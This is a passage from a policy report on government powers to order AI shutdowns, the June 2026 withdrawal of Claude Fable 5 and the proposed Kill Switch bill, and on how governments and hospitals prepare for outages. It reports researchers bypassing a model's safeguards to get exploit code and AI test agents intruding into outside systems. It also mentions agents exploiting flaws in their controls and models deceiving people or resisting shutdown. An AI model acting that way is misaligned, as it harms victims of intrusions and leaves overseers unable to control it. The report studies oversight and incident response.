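Perez also compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven.

The European Union has the clearest power over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power applies to models on the market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

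The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. These systems must have a stop button or something similar, and a business must suspend its use of a system it has reason to think is dangerous. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to act. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

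South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent physical harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work well in a crisis, because no particular agency is responsible. Since March 2026, Vietnamese agencies have been able to order the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations, but they designed the rules that allow this mainly to control information.

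In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their wider release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents but give officials no power to stop the model involved. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

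### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

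At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

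The letter relied on the Commerce Department's power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

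It is unclear whether these rules cover using a model. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Officials might reply that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds that argument weak, because the department has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

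Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He thinks some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

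The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do.

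On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

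The case shows that the US government can already get a developer to stop a model running on its own servers within hours. But the order was aimed at foreigners and also cut off Americans, and the government never published the standard it applied. CEPA, a policy institute, objected that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government should have remedies proportionate to the problem. An order to fix the filter by a deadline, for example, might have produced the same safeguard without an 18-day outage.

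Some of the damage may last. Lawfare reports that the episode reduced foreign trust in American AI companies. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted more independence. If many customers follow that advice, future shutdown orders will affect fewer of the models in use.

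### What the Kill Switch bill would allow

Six weeks after the withdrawal, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch bill in the U.S. House. It would require large developers to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut a system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. The department could not shut a system down itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, so the company would have to carry out any order.

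Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident can include a model pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if it has not hurt anyone. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary might suspend one group of accounts without cutting off other users.

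The company would have to act as soon as practicable, warn affected users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need and which would make it possible to restore the model later. The department would then check compliance, for example through an inspection, and report to Congress.

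A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

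Perez notes that the bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. Aviation law shows what such conditions could look like. In 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. The agency ended the grounding in 2020 and specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

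Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their AI systems, or about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be ruinous for the smallest of them. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, might prefer to pay for a while. The department also cannot impose a fine until after a hearing, so its power to have the Attorney General go to court may matter more in an emergency.

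The bill fits neither the June withdrawal nor the July intrusion well, though Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as an answer to both. The July agents were taking a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. In June, the government complained that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, not that the model had pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything from its developer. That probably would not have been a covered incident, so officials who wanted the model withdrawn would still have needed export law.

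### The bill's prospects and its rivals

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it in the new Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will hold the fourth-highest post in their House leadership.

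Other bills focus on oversight rather than emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but she had not published new text by 26 November. Lieu opposes any federal law that would prevent states from going further, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

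Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary early-access scheme with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Early review could prevent some emergencies, but it would not settle what to do when a problem appears in a model that officials have already reviewed, as happened with Fable 5.

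### The argument for a mandatory power

Supporters of a power to compel shutdowns have to show that harm can happen faster than ordinary procedures can respond, that developers may not stop in time, that an order would work, and that the power's benefits exceed the risk of abuse or error.

There is good evidence that AI can cause harm quickly. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, whereas a lawsuit can take years. Courts can act faster when necessary, and American judges have issued emergency orders against networks of hijacked computers. But even the power to order an immediate shutdown doesn't help until someone notices the problem. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, so an order from the Secretary would have come too late. The need for speed is at least as good a reason to make developers monitor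 their models and maintain a working way to shut them down as it is to let the government order shutdowns.

It is less clear that developers would refuse to stop. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June warning because they misjudged the warning, and the company ended the tests itself once it understood what was happening. In Perez's study, withdrawals by companies were the most common kind of stop. A shutdown order matters most when a company knows about a danger but disagrees about how serious it is, or fears losing customers to a competitor. Sacks described the June dispute in those terms, but Anthropic's evidence makes it a poor example. Supporters of such orders can reply that waiting for a clear case would be reckless, since the first one might be a catastrophe.

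An order would probably work against a model on its developer's servers, as one did in June. It would do little about open-weight models or stolen copies, which nobody can recall, and a foreign developer might ignore it. The Kill Switch bill leaves out the cloud companies and other firms whose machines an agent may be using. Perez wants emergency orders to cover them, which would make the orders more effective but give officials power over many more businesses.

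The most serious objections to a power to order shutdowns are that it could be abused or used in error. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was challenging the label in court when the June order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, according to Rozenshtein. Because officials gave no detailed reasons for the order, outsiders could not rule out that they wanted to punish the company, though none of this proves it.

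A shutdown ordered by honest mistake can also be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government soon issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

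Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. People who want to limit such powers therefore ask for a narrow trigger, published reasons, an early expiry date and review by someone other than the official who gave the order. The Kill Switch bill has a defined trigger and eventual court review, but no expiry date. The Secretary would have to explain an order to Congress but not to the public.

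The best reply is that the United States already has an emergency power over AI, with fewer limits than the bill would set. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a proper law, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. However, the bill would leave export controls in place, so officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could send another letter like the one in June.

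A narrow power to shut down models on developers' servers therefore seems better than the present arrangement, but only if officials must use it instead of export controls in cases like Fable 5's. Congress should also require an expiry date, conditions for restarting the model, and a court decision within days.

### When a stoppage is worth its cost

Suppose shutting down a model would cost its developer and users $300 million, and the harm that officials fear would cost $20 billion. The shutdown is justified on expected cost if it has more than a 1.5% chance of averting the harm, because 1.5% of $20 billion is $300 million.

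That percentage is the chance that the harm is coming multiplied by the chance that the order would prevent it. If an attack has a 5% chance of happening and the shutdown has a 40% chance of stopping it, the shutdown has a 2% chance of averting the harm. This is worth $400 million on average, so the order passes the test. If attackers could easily switch to another model, the shutdown might have only a 20% chance of stopping them. It would then be worth $200 million and fail the test. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when its main objection was that other public models could do the same things.

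A shutdown that passes the test may still not be the best choice. Suppose a new filter would cost $30 million and have a 32% chance of stopping the attack, compared with 40% for the shutdown. The filter would avert $320 million of harm on average, so its net benefit would be $290 million, compared with $100 million for the shutdown.

The calculation also uses rough guesses as if they were measurements. Officials with a few hours and one disputed report could not reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, yet the decision depends on the difference. The calculation leaves out who bears the losses. A small business that relies on the model may lose its income for weeks to protect people who never learn they were in danger.

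Finally, it covers only one decision at a time. If officials ordered a shutdown whenever the chance of disaster was just 1.5%, they would order about 67 for every disaster they averted, at a total cost of $20 billion. The other 66 would look like mistakes. Companies might become less willing to report problems that could lead to another order, and more customers might move to models that no government can shut down.

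## How governments and dependent services prepare

Governments and the services that rely on AI have to plan for incidents and shutdowns beforehand, as they do for floods and epidemics. A shutdown order can stop a model, but people still have to find the other organisations the model has harmed and keep hospitals running without it.

### What preparedness adds to prevention

Zhang and colleagues compare disaster-prevention measures to fire-resistant building codes and damage-limiting measures to fire escapes. A building needs both because the codes sometimes fail.

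In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign group stealing a model's weights, and people getting round a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees see the danger coming but don't know which official to tell. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and a government unit that would alert national security advisers. It also recommends placing inspectors inside the companies, as is done at nuclear plants.

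It also recommends that officials agree in advance on triggers, which are warning signs that will start the emergency plan. Without them, people may spend the first hours arguing about whether the event is serious, or misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

A lead agency is useful because information about an incident is spread across organisations. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. An agency with a contact at every large developer could have asked them all that day to check their tests, three days before OpenAI began stopping its agents. The agency would also need contacts at cloud companies, since an agent may be running on rented machines.

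Rehearsals show whether emergency contacts answer. A recovery plan sets out which services to restore first and who decides when it is safe to restore them.

### Two proposals and the evidence for them

In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous and which warning signs to look for.

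The report's recommendations follow the stages of an emergency response. For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition of an emergency and criteria for identifying one, improve their tests and track large computing resources. For escalation, developers should write clear procedures and train staff to use them, while governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, developers should prepare fast, flexible measures, and both governments and developers should protect model weights from theft.

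Gruetzemacher considers a later stage, when a system is already outside human control. Responders first contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then relax the restrictions. He suggests running restarted computers in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked them.

He also proposes a rule that officials should use drastic measures roughly when the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the measures would do. This could lead them to act too late. Suppose a shutdown would cost £1 billion and the damage from an incident doubles every hour. Officials who wait until the damage reaches £1 billion lose £2 billion in total. If they had acted three hours earlier, the damage would have been £125 million and the total loss about £1.1 billion. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would still prevent, although officials would have to estimate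 that damage.

Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two kinds. The first keeps it physically possible to regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded permission from a system that people control, and power stations could have manual shut-offs that no hacker can bypass. The second helps society survive the response, through food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. He thinks officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can live through it. He also suggests that strong preparations might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances as a human enemy might.

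There is little evidence for either proposal. Somani and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, which supports the concern but doesn't show that the remedies would work. Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual and borrows from the automatic halts used in share trading and nuclear reactors. Those are real precedents for accidents, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, might try to get around its shutdown system. He acknowledges that he leaves out detection and says little about international coordination, which a large incident would require.

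*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a survey of 24 US experts because it remains uncertain how well any of the proposed policies work. The best evidence for preparedness is indirect. The July intrusion showed that delays, missing contacts and unclear authority make an incident worse, and a plan can fix all of these cheaply.

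### What four governments have in place

The United States gives AI developers detailed advice but imposes few obligations on them. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls placed on them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They advise developers to check that monitors and shutdown tools work before restarting any agent.

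The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies invite developers to tell both NIST and the National Security Agency about incidents and near misses. Legally required cyber incident reports go to a third agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Developers therefore have official contacts, but not the single emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues wanted, so a developer that loses control of an agent at night might not know whom to call first.

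The practices also do not cover an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because they apply only to actions that nobody told the agent to take. That distinction may be sensible for an investigator, but responders often cannot tell the two cases apart in the first hours, so their plan has to work for both.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a section on misuse and malfunctions, and to set up a group that could run exercises. The government has already held one related exercise, in which Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, brought together more than 60 cyber professionals from civilian agencies to discuss faster and larger attacks, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*. He concluded that agencies could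 no longer handle a massive incident by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files. A discussion can reveal such gaps, but it doesn't test whether anyone can close them under pressure.

The United Kingdom began planning more recently. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan's reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned research by AISI and up to £27 million for alignment projects, but no plan. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that officials were developing plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the reason for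 a separate plan is that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

The government is also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including a way to report near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She also pointed out that the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services. A hospital might then have to report an attack by an AI agent, while the agent's developer would not have to.

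China has the most complete emergency system on paper. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing emergencies and preparing for them, watching for early signs of trouble, rescuing people once an emergency begins, and rebuilding afterwards. Officials have used this system for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, so the agencies involved have practice moving people and supplies. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories. However, the current rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues think China still needs to do a lot of technical work before the system could handle an AI catastrophe.

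The EU relies mainly on developers. Those that follow its code of practice must define levels of risk for their models, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level. That could give authorities time to prepare. But the code covers only models and their developers, so it has no guidance for hospitals or power companies on how to keep operating during an emergency.

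| Government | In place by early December 2026 | Announced or under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary practices for developers; one discussion exercise on faster cyberattacks | New NIST guidance on AI incidents; possible further exercises |
| United Kingdom | Testing of models before release; AI searches for flaws in government software | A response plan for agent incidents; near-miss reporting; a Cabinet committee on AI |
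| China | A general emergency system that lists AI security; response guidelines for AI services | More detailed technical standards |
| European Union | Incident reporting by developers of the most capable models; a voluntary code with risk levels | Incident reporting for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

### When the developer is in another country

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The 84 days may include time before OpenAI noticed the breach. Either way, a victim that keeps network records for only 30 days would have lost most of the evidence by the time the warning arrived. The article therefore advises organisations to keep records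 for longer, and criticises the US practices for addressing developers but not the people their agents may harm.

Many organisations may need such warnings. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A warning should give the times of the activity, the internet addresses involved and any passwords the agent obtained, so that the victim can search its systems. Developers could send it directly to the victim and to the national cyber agency, which may know of other victims.

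A country that does not host the developer can block the agent's traffic and repair its own systems, but it usually cannot make the developer stop the model or hand over records. The EU has some influence because developers want to sell their models there. A smaller country may have to depend on the developer's goodwill or help from the host government.

The host government may have other priorities. In September, Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American ones had finished. The UK has since regained early access for AISI, which gives it some warning of what a model can do but no control over how the developer runs it.

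UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed that countries agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its aims is for developers to report incidents quickly, according to 10 Downing Street. A more modest agreement would be a list of contacts in each country who can be reached day and night. Governments could set this up without first settling their disagreements about regulation.

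### What fails when a model stops

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows how little notice customers may get. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a speaker in the House of Lords, Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days. A company could postpone work for an evening, but few can do so for that long.

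Losing a model can also affect organisations that never chose it. A hospital may buy its record software, appointment system and phone assistant from three companies that all send requests to the same model. If that model stops, all three services could be disrupted at once. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, advises organisations to list the models in their important processes, the companies that provide them and the data connected to them. He thinks small companies are especially exposed because they have less money to spend on several models.

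Defensive measures can also interrupt services that depend on ordinary software. When AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, governments and companies around the world took sites offline on 22 October to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

A second supplier helps only when it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a model is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and so is its backup. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. But if half of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud company, both will be down for at least 44 hours. Two American suppliers would also give a foreign customer little protection against another export order that covered both.

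A service can sometimes keep its most important function going without the system that failed. On 27 November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to some online services, which it later attributed to a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that benefits and pensions were paid as normal. The department also promised not to penalise people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. Such a rule change costs little and doesn't depend on the disrupted systems.

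### A hospital's records without its model

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' histories and turn doctors' dictation into notes. The records are in an ordinary database. The developer withdraws the model at six o'clock on a Friday evening.

No records are lost, but staff now have to read the full histories and type the notes. If this takes an extra ten minutes for each of 240 patients a day, it adds 40 hours of work, or five eight-hour shifts. The hospital can cover the first night by calling in staff and postponing routine appointments. Over 18 days, it would need 720 extra hours of staff time. Staff also need regular practice, because a doctor who has relied on summaries for years may be slow to find an allergy in a long record.

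An older version of the model may be the easiest replacement, since the software already works with it. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some customers could have switched the same evening. Switching to an older version will not help if it has the same fault or if the order covers it too.

The hospital could instead use a second supplier's model, provided it has tested that model beforehand. Suppose the second model leaves out an allergy in 4 of 200 old records. At that rate, it would miss about five a day, so the hospital should use it only if someone checks allergies by hand. A third option is to run an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines. No developer could withdraw the model, but the hospital would have to buy the hardware.

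Before switching to another model, the hospital needs to know why the first one stopped. If hidden instructions in a patient's file had misled it, a different model reading the same file might make the same mistake. Software that switches models automatically could therefore restart the problem the shutdown was meant to end. Automatic switching is reasonable for a simple outage, but a person should approve any switch after a safety shutdown.

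The hospital must also check what the model wrote before it stopped. If the model had been altering records since Tuesday, Thursday night's backup would contain the errors too. The hospital would have to restore Monday's backup and re-enter four days of genuine changes from paper notes and system logs. It therefore needs to keep several backups from different dates, at least one of them inaccessible from the main network, and to practise restoring them.

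Many organisations could not quickly stop an AI agent themselves. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and so has an interest in this result, but the share is large enough to take seriously.

### Resilience and its limits

Some people think society should invest mainly in resilience, such as patched software, disease surveillance and good backups. These protect people whichever model causes the harm, including open-weight and stolen ones. They also help against human criminals and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if the worst fears about AI prove wrong.

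The NCSC's 2026 review of 337 incidents found that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. In two British pilot programmes, AI helped to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software from 18 government departments, but that total does not show how serious the flaws were. A better measure is how long organisations take to fix a known weakness. A central monitoring service has helped to cut that time from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

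Disease surveillance can have a large effect because outbreaks grow quickly. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller, with perhaps 10,000 people infected instead of 250,000. The UK plans to spend £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

The main objection is that some harms leave no time to recover. Even eight days is a long time in a cyberattack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Automatic defences may still limit the damage, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup, but patients may die while the records are unavailable. Even if doctors noticed a new disease very early, it could kill many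 people before there was a vaccine. A permanent loss of control would, by definition, be impossible to recover from.

Resilience therefore deserves priority against cyberattacks and outages, where the same weaknesses cause most of the harm and people can usually repair the damage. It is a poor substitute for prevention where a single failure could be irreversible, such as when a developer decides whether to release the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Even in those cases, resilience can give responders more options. For example, officials could hardly cut a region's power for three days to stop an AI system if its hospitals had only one day of fuel.
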